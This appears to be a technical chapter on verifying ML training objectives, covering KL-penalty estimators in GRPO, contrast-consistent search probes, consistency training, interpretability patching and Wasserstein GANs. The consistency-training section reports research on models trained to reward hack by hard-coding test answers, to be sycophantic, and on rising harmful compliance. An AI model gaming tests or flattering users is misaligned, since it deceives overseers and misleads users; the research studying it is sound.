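| β | Reverse KL (target) | Forward KL (K3 in the loss) |
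|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.7% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 95.2% |

At β = 0.1, a developer who uses K3 in the loss gets a policy that gives the worse response about a thousand times as often as it would under the stated objective. The developer didn't choose this extra caution, though it may help if the reward model is unreliable.

Tang and Munos tested these predictions on a problem with 100 possible responses, where they could compute everything exactly. As they averaged over more samples, the error of the correct gradient estimates kept shrinking, while the errors of the gradients from putting K1 or K3 in the loss leveled off. They then started the policy far from the reference and minimized the penalty alone. With K1 in the loss, the KL divergence rose, probably because the zero-average noise moved the parameters at random. K3 lowered the divergence, but more slowly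 than the correct gradient. When they added a reward, training with K3 converged to the forward-KL optimum instead of the intended one.

### Multiplying by a probability ratio

DeepSeek has since changed its formula. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on one of its models, multiplies K3 by π(y)/π_old(y), where π_old is the version of the policy that generated the response. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* gives the same correction for GRPO.

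The correction works even when the two versions are identical. The ratio is then 1 and leaves the value unchanged, but its gradient is ∇log π(y), so differentiating the product also produces the missing second sum. K3's two parts add up to a weight of (1 − w) + (w − 1 − log w) = −log w, which is K2's weight. For samples from the current policy, corrected K3 in the loss, K2 in the loss and K1 in the reward therefore have the same gradient for each response. Kezhao Liu proves the equivalence of the last two and describes K3 in the loss as a first-order approximation to them, since 1 − w is close to −log w when w is close to 1.

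The approximation is worst for responses that have become rare. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.1% and the reference gives it 10%, w is 100. K3's weight is then −99, compared with −4.6 after the correction. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes noisy updates and unstable training to these large weights.

The correction works only if the ratio has a gradient. Software usually treats weights that only adjust for older samples as constants. If it treats this ratio the same way, the correction does nothing for samples from the current policy, because their ratio equals 1. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses two ratios. It multiplies K3 by a ratio that equals 1 but has a gradient, and adjusts for older samples with a second ratio, held constant.

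The adjustment for older samples matters because developers often generate a large batch and then update the policy several times on it. Suppose the older policy gave each response 50%, and the current one again gives 80% and 20%. Without the adjustment, K2 in the loss gives an average gradient of 0.41 instead of 0.22, and K1 in the loss gives −0.30 instead of 0. Minimizing K1 on older samples makes those samples less likely, which moves the current policy further from the older one. This may be why Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the loss became even less stable when they trained on older samples.

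### Responses with many tokens

The KL divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Training code usually estimates the divergence at each token, adds up the estimates and differentiates the total. Even with K2, the resulting gradient leaves out how a token affects the divergence at later tokens.

Suppose every response has two tokens, and the policy and the reference both choose A or B as the first token with equal probability. After A, they also agree on the second token. After B, the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, while the reference gives each 0.5. The KL divergence after B is 0.193, and the policy chooses B half the time, so the divergence of the whole response is 0.096. The policy could reduce it by choosing B less often. The exact gradient for the logit of B is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.193 = 0.048, but a token-level loss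 gives that logit a gradient of zero because the policy and the reference agree on the first token.

The exact gradient multiplies each token's ∇log π by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. The token-level version keeps only the token's own log-ratio. Putting K1 in the reward restores the missing terms if the algorithm multiplies the total for the response by the gradient of the whole response's log-probability. Applying K2 once to the log-ratio of the whole response also restores them.

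K3 has a further problem with sequences. Its gradient for each token is that of the forward KL, but the preceding text comes from the policy, whereas a true forward KL would average over text from the reference. Tang and Munos point out that the token-level K3 loss therefore doesn't correspond to even a partial gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence.

They measured the effect by distilling a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one, training the smaller model to match the larger one's probabilities on text the smaller model generates. Here the larger model was the reference, so the policy started far from it. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the sequence-level KL, while K3 reduced it little. The sequence-level gradient did better than either, especially with noise reduction.

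In an ordinary reward-training experiment, Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with a reward for matching the correct answer. With β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient reached similar rewards at each KL divergence. K1 in the loss had the most divergence for a given reward, whatever the coefficient. Tang and Munos suggest that K3 did well because the policy stayed near the reference, and that longer training might reveal a difference between K3 and the correct gradient.

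### The four placements in full training runs

Shah and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same mathematics dataset, using fresh samples, four values of β from 0.05 to 1, and responses of up to 1,024 tokens.

| Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
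| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus a forward-KL term | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss should have the same effect as using no penalty, but it destabilized Llama at every coefficient tested except 0.1 and Qwen at some, including 1. Shah and colleagues suggest that noise is the cause. In the two-response example, K1's gradient averages zero but has a standard deviation of 0.4, almost twice the size of the true gradient. A larger β increases this noise.

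Of the two stable placements, K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss on all the evaluations at β = 0.05. For Qwen, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which it hadn't trained on. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

A further run with Qwen gives better evidence that the gradient is responsible. Shah and colleagues put K3 in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient correct. Training had collapsed with K3 in the reward alone, but with K3 in both places the model trained about as well as with K1 in the reward, and better than with K3 in the loss alone.

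They also trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle, using responses from policies 5 to 20 updates old. All four placements have biased gradients in that setting. Training was still stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but it was unstable with the other two placements and with no penalty.

These results don't show that enforcing the stated objective more accurately always produces a better model. Smaller coefficients gave better results in the mathematics runs, and in a code-reasoning experiment with fresh samples, training without any KL penalty did best. Shah and colleagues also tracked the forward KL and the variety of the model's outputs, but neither measure explained why K1 in the reward did better.

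*EMA Policy Gradient* argues for a different target. A sequence-level penalty counts everything that follows a token against that token, which the paper considers unhelpful when reasoning is long and rewards are reliable. The paper reports training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine and testing it on seven datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| WARP (sequence-level KL, moving reference) | 10.6% |
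| GRPO | 31.2% |
| GRPO with a moving reference | 34.8% |
| The same, with reverse KL computed mostly exactly | 36.4% |
| The same, with forward KL computed mostly exactly | 42.3% |

The methods in the last two rows compute the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens and estimate the rest from a sample. Since K3 in the loss already has a forward-KL gradient, the rise from 34.8% to 42.3% must come mainly from reducing noise, not from changing direction. The reverse KL reached a similar score, 42.5%, once the paper added a term that spreads probability over more tokens. WARP's low score is weaker evidence against sequence-level penalties, because WARP is a separate method that may differ in other ways.

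Tang and Munos call K3's forward-KL gradient a bug, but it is the right gradient if a developer deliberately chooses a token-level forward KL. In that case, the logged value is wrong. K3 averages 0.193 in the two-response example, while the forward KL is 0.223. *EMA Policy Gradient* includes an estimator, K5, with the right value and gradient for this target.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start from masked text and fill it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They don't directly provide the probability of a response, so *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a lower bound on the log-probability and applies each estimator to the whole response.

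On Sudoku puzzles, K2 trained steadily and reached the highest reward. K1 made some progress, then collapsed to zero reward as its KL estimate turned negative and its gradients grew. K3's reward stayed low throughout. The derivation predicts the results for K1 and K2, but K3 has a second fault here. It contains w, the exponential of a difference in log-probability that can be large over a whole response. A difference of 20 makes w about 485 million. Ou and colleagues observed extreme spikes in K3's gradient, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the wrong direction from that of the exponential.

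The paper's main text defines K3 correctly, but a formula in its appendix inverts the ratio, so anyone reproducing the experiment should also check the code. In the two-response example, the inverted formula would average 0.55 instead of 0.19.

### Why nobody may notice

Training logs usually contain the average KL estimate, which is correct for K1 and K3 even if their gradients are wrong. A rising curve can be a sign of a wrong gradient, but developers also expect the divergence to rise as the policy learns. For example, in a January 2025 discussion of Open Instruct, an open-source training library, the developer vwxyzjn (2025) reported that a run with a corrected KL term seemed to have an even higher KL than the earlier, incorrect run. Another user replied that K1 is a decent estimator of the divergence but that its gradient does not correctly estimate the divergence's gradient.

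The logged loss is no more informative. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, so the reward terms in the loss cancel and only β times the KL estimate remains. The forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* describes a run in which the loss was close to zero but the gradient clearly wasn't.

Small coefficients also hide the error. DeepSeek used β = 0.001 for its R1 reasoning model, a penalty so weak that the reward dominates the gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics, where software can check the answers. Benchmark scores can therefore even improve when the penalty fails. The penalty matters more when the reward is a learned model of human preferences, so a developer who tests it only on mathematics could miss a fault that causes trouble in preference training.

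### What training libraries do now

Several libraries now offer a correct gradient, but not always by default. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the mid-2026 documentation for its TRL library, still defines the penalty with K3. It includes DeepSeek's correction as an option, `use_bias_correction_kl`, which is off by default. β also defaults to zero, so turning on the correction alone has no effect. TRL's *Paper Index* has a recipe that sets both. With β at zero, TRL doesn't load the reference model or log the KL divergence, so users who want to track the policy's drift have to measure it separately.

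The documentation for nano-verl, a relative of the verl library, offers K1, K2 and K3 as losses, along with versions marked with a plus sign. According to nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page, these keep the chosen estimator's value but use K2's gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) writes out the method for K3:

K3+ = K2 − fixed(K2) + fixed(K3),

where "fixed" tells the software to treat a quantity as a constant. The two K2 terms cancel in the value but not in the gradient. This corrects the gradient at each token for fresh samples, but it doesn't restore a token's effect on later ones.

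Shah and colleagues list the settings that put K1 in the reward in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. They add that another library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL loss. Since an update can change any of these defaults, developers need a test they can rerun.

### A unit test for the gradient

A model with a tiny vocabulary makes the exact gradient easy to compute. With three tokens and responses of length four, there are only 81 possible responses. The test has four steps:

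1. Give the policy and the reference different random logits, including different logits for different preceding tokens.
2. Compute the reverse KL as a sum over all responses and differentiate the whole sum, including the probabilities. This gives the exact gradient.
3. Set the task reward to zero and β to 1, run the library's own loss on every response, and average the resulting gradients, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The weights must be constants, or the software will differentiate them and hide the error.
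4. Compare the two gradients parameter by parameter.

Averaging over every response removes sampling noise, so a correct implementation should match almost to machine precision. The table gives the results for the two-token example above. The gradient for the remaining logit, for the second token after A, is zero in every row.

| Penalty | Logit of B as first token | Second-token logit after B |
|---|---|---|
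| Exact reverse KL | 0.048 | 0.111 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| K2 in the loss, per token | 0 | 0.111 |
| K3 in the loss, per token | 0 | 0.150 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.048 | −0.039 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.048 | 0.111 |
| K2 in the loss, whole response | 0.048 | 0.111 |
| K3 in the reward and the loss | 0.048 | 0.111 |

K2 applied per token would pass a test that used only one-token responses, and K3 in the reward would pass a test that checked only the first logit. If the stated target is a token-level penalty, step 2 has to hold the probabilities of the preceding tokens fixed, and K2 per token then passes.

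The test result also depends on the choice of logits. Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference, where every gradient in the table would be zero, so every implementation would pass. If the policy gave a probability of 0.52 and the reference 0.50, K3 in the loss would still pass with a tolerance of 1%.

Other parts of the algorithm can interfere with the test. GRPO often divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group, so when the task reward is zero, it rescales a penalty included in the reward. The test should either turn off this scaling or compare only the directions of the gradients. A second run with samples from an older policy checks the importance ratio.

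Shah and colleagues used a sampled version of this test, with binary sequences whose probabilities depend on the number of ones so far. They compared each placement with the exact gradient over 200 trials of 1,000 sequences, and only K1 in the reward had a consistently small bias.

If a library is too complex to test the KL penalty in isolation, a developer can start from a fine-tuned model, set the task reward to zero and train with the penalty alone. The divergence from the reference should fall. This test would detect K1 in the loss, but K3 in the loss would pass it, because the forward and reverse KL have the same minimum.

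## Looking for unwanted solutions that satisfy the loss

Even if the intended solution minimizes a loss, unwanted solutions may minimize it too. The seventh check is to list all the other solutions that minimize the loss and ask what besides the loss determines which minimizer training finds. The paired-input test for sliced distances also looked for ties, but only between two chosen inputs.

### Contrast-consistent search

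Language models trained on human judgements can learn to repeat human mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read a model's knowledge without those judgements, from its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

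CCS turns each yes/no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and collects the model's activations on both. It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word alone gives no signal. A probe (a small classifier) then converts each vector of activations φ into a probability σ(θ·φ + b) that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the one for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

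(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, consistency, penalizes the two probabilities for not adding up to one. The second, confidence, keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever labeling gave the higher accuracy.

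Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after correcting for any general preference for one answer, and a probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. When a prompt full of wrong answers reduced one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, the accuracy of CCS with that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

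### Any yes/no feature reaches zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy these conditions, although Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth were likely to. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let the probe output p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q). The consistency term is then (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0. The confidence term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The table shows this for the feature "the question mentions a cat".

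| Question | Right answer | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Cat probe (p⁺, p⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have zero loss on every question, but the cat probe gets only half the answers right.

The loss is zero only when, for each question, one of the two probabilities is 1 and the other is 0. Either one can be the 1, so four questions have 16 perfect solutions, and the 600 training questions that Burns and colleagues took from most datasets have about 10^180.

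A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version of their result for imperfect probes. Replacing probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer to one question and leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The original confidence term would change, because it only rewards probabilities near 0. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric term that also rewards probabilities near 1, which keeps the total loss the same. Reversing any set of answers in this way therefore doesn't affect the loss.

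These theorems show that the unwanted probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to express them and that training may not find them. If a question mentions a cat, both its "Yes" and "No" texts do, so a direction that encoded only this would give both texts the same probability. The cat probe therefore needs a direction that combines the mention of a cat with the last word. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that language models represent such combinations.

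With few training questions, a linear probe has even more freedom. If the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are training texts, and the texts' activations are linearly independent before CCS subtracts the averages, a probe can get arbitrarily close to zero loss with any set of answers except all "yes" or all "no", which the subtraction rules out.

### What selects the solution

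Farquhar and colleagues added irrelevant features to the data to test which solution training finds. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, prompts about the sentiment of film reviews, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The CCS probes' accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. Many of them instead identified the random word with 100% accuracy, while others, which differed only in their starting values, did not. A probe trained on the right answers still classified sentiment well, so the activations did contain that information.

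In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The CCS probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the last word of the text. A model trained to follow instructions was more resistant, and showed a clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

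In a third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed her avoiding the answer "company" because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for texts about companies. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three other models.

The probes seem to find the most prominent feature, meaning the one along which the activations vary most. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) traces this to the confidence term. A probability near 0 or 1 requires a large projection on the probe's direction, and projections are largest where the activations vary most. On five datasets where CCS works well, Schouten and Bloem trained probes with each term alone. Probes trained on the confidence term averaged 81–100% accuracy, close to the 87–100% of the full loss, while those trained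 on the consistency term averaged only 60–70%. The researchers who developed CCS based it on consistency, but most of its accuracy comes from the confidence term, which they added to rule out a trivial solution.

Burns and colleagues' own results support the same conclusion. They also classified examples using the first principal component of the differences between paired activations, which is the direction of greatest variance. This method doesn't use the CCS loss, but its accuracy was 70.1%, only 1.1 points lower than that of CCS.

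### Can prominence be a good guide?

Burns and colleagues see the same result as support for their method. The two texts in a pair are nearly identical except that one is true and the other false, so truth should account for much of the difference between their activations. In their experiments, CCS often needed very few examples, and a probe trained on one task usually worked on others. Probes trained on product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, which a feature specific to one dataset would be unlikely to achieve.

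This is a good argument for trying CCS, but prominence depends on the data and the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues also expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps predict what they write. Each set of beliefs would satisfy negation consistency just as well as the model's own knowledge does, so adding more rules of logic to the loss might not separate them.

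Some distractors can be removed before training. Suppose that, along some direction, changing the last word from "No" to "Yes" adds 3 in the "Banana" prompts and 1 in the "Shed" prompts. CCS subtracts the overall average of 2, which leaves +1 and −1, a perfect yes/no feature unrelated to truth. Laurito and colleagues first group similar prompts and subtract the averages within each group, which leaves 0 in both. They group prompts by the average of each pair's activations. Each pair contains one true and one false text, so this average contains little information about which text is true, and the grouping should leave the truth feature intact.

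With random words added to the prompts, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for a probe trained on the right answers. It would also remove the cat feature if questions about cats formed their own group. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't separate what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing.

Schouten and Bloem look for directions along which the sum of the two paired activations is small relative to the overall variation. This problem has a closed-form solution, so the result doesn't depend on the starting values, and its accuracy is similar to that of CCS. The method also helps to diagnose failures. On datasets where CCS gives different results from run to run, the texts in a pair differ in more than one feature. But any feature with exactly opposite values in the two texts makes the sum zero, so the new criterion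 can't distinguish truth from the cat feature either.

Supervised probes avoid this ambiguity if their labels are right. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives some reason for optimism, finding that the truth directions of affirmative statements and of statements in general are more alike in more capable models. But labels are hardest to get for questions that people can't answer, and CCS was developed for those questions. CCS also depends on human choices because, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes, it needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

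*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS alongside newer methods, including probes trained on easy questions and applied to hard ones. No method worked reliably under all the conditions tested. On political statements, for example, most methods detected the speaker's political leaning even when the model was prompted to judge whether the statement was true. Combining several probes, or mixing supervised and unsupervised training, helped only partly.

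They also tested CCS on unbalanced data, which is hard for it because of the subtraction step. Suppose a probe is meant to detect malicious computer scripts, and the truth feature is +1 for safe scripts and −1 for malicious ones. In a balanced dataset, the feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If 99% of the scripts are safe, the average is 0.98, and subtracting it leaves +0.02 for safe scripts and −1.98 for malicious ones. The variance falls to 0.04, so many other features could be more prominent. If all the training scripts are safe, the subtraction removes the truth feature entirely.

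Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. A good method should give the value judgements intermediate scores, but CCS's confidence term penalizes intermediate probabilities.

Anyone who uses such a probe can check it by training it from many starting values and comparing the answers. If the answers differ, the loss has several solutions that training can find. The probes in the Alice experiment mostly agreed with one another, so agreement isn't enough to show that a probe has found truth. The test also needs an added distractor, such as a character's opinion.

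### Consistency training

CCS leaves the language model unchanged, but consistency training changes it by rewarding similar answers when developers rephrase a prompt, sample again or ask for a different format. This costs less because it uses the model's own outputs instead of human labels.

A model that always answers correctly minimizes such a loss, and so does one that always agrees with the user. If a user asks whether the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, the second model answers yes however the question is phrased, although the correct answer is 6. The loss doesn't distinguish between the two models, so the outcome depends largely on where training starts. For example, suppose a developer samples three answers to each prompt and trains on the majority answer. If the model wrongly agrees with users 60% of the time, 65% of the new labels will wrongly agree too. If it starts at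 40%, only 35% will. Repeated rounds would push the rate of wrong agreement towards 100% in the first case and towards zero in the second.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first trained seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to misbehave. They then applied seven consistency methods to the models and recorded how often each fault became less common.

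| Fault | Runs in which it decreased |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow harmful data | 72% |
| Reward hacking, such as hard-coding the answers to tests | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading correlations in the data | 50% |
| Sycophancy, or agreeing with wrong answers | 25% |

Activation consistency training makes a model's activations on a prompt with a biasing cue match those on the same prompt without it. In Africa and Mani's experiments, it reduced reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points but increased sycophancy by 19. Earlier studies had used it successfully against sycophancy, and Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting model. The earlier studies began with normally trained models, whose answers to prompts without the cue were usually not sycophantic. In the new experiments, those answers were often sycophantic already, and the method taught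 the model to repeat them.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that are stable under rephrasing and resampling, and weakens brittle ones. As evidence, they report that the training labels a small and a large model produced differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model's answers to varied prompts.

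Agreement also isn't the only cause. When Africa and Mani trained each model on one of its own answers to each prompt, without selecting or comparing answers, reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs. Sycophancy hardly changed (−0.7 points), but it rose by 4.2 points when they selected each model's most confident answer and by 7.8 points when the model revised its own draft. The decline in reward hacking may therefore come mostly from training on self-generated text, and the rise in sycophancy from selecting or revising the answers.

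The risk for an ordinary chatbot may be smaller than the table suggests. Consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but had almost no average effect (−0.2 points) on versions already trained to follow instructions. However, the models' average score on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. Developers need to measure known faults before and after consistency training, because the consistency loss can fall whether or not those faults get worse.

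### Directions that change behaviour

Interpretability researchers often want to find where a model represents a feature, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence. A common method is to run the model on two inputs, A and B, that differ in the feature, and to move B's activations along one direction v until their projection on v equals A's:

patched activation = act_B + (v·act_A − v·act_B) · v, where v has length 1.

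To test whether a direction v in a model's activations contains a feature, researchers run the model on input B but replace the activations' component along v with its value from input A. If the model then responds to B as it would to A, v seems to contain the feature. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find the v that best produces this change. Its loss measures the effect on behaviour, but researchers want to know what the model normally uses.

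*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to show that these can differ. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which is x. Only the third value contributes to the output, because the first has a weight of 0 and the second is dormant, meaning it is always 0.

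Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1. Patching along the third value changes the hidden values to (1, 0, 5) and gives an output of 5, as intended. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. The first value depends on x but doesn't affect the output. The patch uses the difference in that value to activate the second value, which is 0 without the patch.

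This unwanted solution is one of many. For a direction (a, b, c) of length 1, the patch changes the output by (a + c)(2b + c) times the difference between the two inputs. It therefore works perfectly whenever (a + c)(2b + c) = 1, which is true along a curve of directions. A search that looks only at the output cannot distinguish the direction the network uses from the others on that curve.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the language model GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off as John is giving something to someone, the model completes it with "Mary", using the order of the names. The researchers used DAS to find one direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then removed the part of each direction that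 the next relevant step ignores. For the MLP layer, that step ignores at least 2,304 of 3,072 dimensions.

| What the patch replaces | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
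| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part the model ignores is removed, and replacing the whole layer slightly favors the correct name. The direction in the residual stream keeps its effect in both tests. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so it is even less likely that the layer stores the feature.

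### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They regard such directions as facts about how networks distribute information, and argue that a good direction can also have a large part that the next step ignores. In the tiny network, for example, the accepted answer is the third value, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the ignored part of this direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

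This counterexample depends on the length of the remainder. If the remainder is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the accepted direction passes. But the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same remainder after rescaling and also passes. Without rescaling, that direction gives 2.6, which is better than the accepted direction. The test therefore can't identify the right direction in the tiny network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the next step reads hundreds of dimensions instead of one.

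Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the MLP layer switched only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as finding nothing. They add that a large relative reduction in the right name's lead over the wrong one can be trivial. If the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, its lead is halved but the answer stays the same. But the lead in GPT-2 was much larger, with average odds of about 33 to 1, and the patch reduced them to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is substantial for a single component, since three such components together would switch the answer.

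The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed a model's answers to factual questions, for example so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that many directions could produce a given answer, and that such a direction would probably not work for other facts. Testing on new facts would have eliminated many of these directions. But in the experiment with names, Makelov and colleagues did test on new names and sentences, and the MLP direction still had its effect, so testing on new data isn't enough to remove the problem.

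A developer who only wants to change a model's output can use any direction that does so reliably, but one who wants to monitor the model's reasoning needs the direction the model actually uses. Otherwise the monitor may track information that doesn't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because earlier layers can't pass information around it at that point in the text. The direction they found there had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most strongly affects the later components that read the names' order, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

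## Finding out what produced the improvement

A method can raise benchmark scores for a reason other than the one its developers give. The eighth check uses three experiments to look for the actual cause. Researchers can track the surrogate and the exact target during training, on a problem small enough for the target to be computed. They can run a placebo test, which repeats the method with the supposedly essential structure destroyed but the scale of the numbers unchanged. They can also compare the method with a simpler one tuned with equal effort.

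### Following the exact target during training

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other: a generator that produces images and a critic that learns to tell them from real ones. In a Wasserstein GAN, the critic is supposed to measure the Wasserstein distance with p = 1 between real and generated images. By a duality theorem, this distance is the largest value that

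(average of f over real images) − (average of f over generated images)

can take for any function f whose slope never exceeds 1. If the real point is 0 and the generated one is 3, for example, f(x) = −x gives 0 − (−3) = 3. The critic network takes the place of f, and a gradient penalty keeps its slope close to 1.

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) tested whether the critic finds this maximum in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*. They solved the transport problem exactly between two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs, which gave a distance of 41.21. They then trained a critic on batches of 64 for 300,000 steps, although a critic normally gets ten or fewer between generator updates. Its estimate, divided by its steepest measured slope, was only about a tenth of the true distance. They also tracked both quantities while a generator trained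 on a two-dimensional problem with eight clusters, and at the end the true distance was 6.92 times the estimate.

An estimate that is too small doesn't prove that the gradient is wrong. Multiplying the critic by a constant changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, and a critic that is steep at only a few points looks worse after the division than it is. Comparing two ways to train the critic gives stronger evidence. The c-transform method estimates the distance between two batches much more accurately than the gradient penalty does. But on a dataset of celebrity faces, the c-transform method produced blurry images, while the gradient penalty produced realistic ones. The gradient penalty's loss didn't fall as its images improved.

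One reason is that the average distance between small batches is not smallest for a perfect generator. Suppose the real data are the four corners (±1, ±1) of a square, equally common, and each batch contains one point. A perfect generator picks corners at random, so its average distance from a random real point is (0 + 2 + 2 + 2√2)/4, or about 1.71. A generator that always produces the center of the square is always about 1.41 away, so it has the lower loss. Stanczuk and colleagues found the same effect with faces. The average distance from a batch of real faces was 47.91 for copies of the average face, 39.44 for a set of cluster centers, and higher than both for another batch of real faces. Larger batches reduce the error very slowly. For a Gaussian in 20 dimensions, Stanczuk and colleagues estimate that reducing it to 0.1 would take more than 10^20 samples.

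To find out whether batch size was the whole problem, they switched to a smoothed transport distance that needs far fewer samples. They also removed the critic and computed the smoothed distance for each batch directly. The images stayed blurry both times. They conclude that the target is unsuitable, because it compares images pixel by pixel and can rate two photographs of one person in different light as very different. However, besides changing the accuracy, the direct computation removes the critic network, whose layers are suited to images, and this could account for some of the blur.

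If the surrogate and the exact target both fall while the results improve, the developers' explanation remains plausible, although something else could have caused both the drop and the improvement. If the results improve but the exact target doesn't fall, some other part of the method must be responsible. If the exact target falls and the results get worse, a more accurate surrogate won't help, and researchers need to reconsider the target.

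### Reward landscapes

In 2018, researchers found that the surrogate objectives of deep policy-gradient algorithms had a different landscape from the rewards that the policies actually earned. The networks meant to predict future reward fitted it badly, and the gradient estimates correlated poorly with the "true" gradient. The algorithms still did well on benchmarks, so their scores were not evidence that they worked as the theory described.

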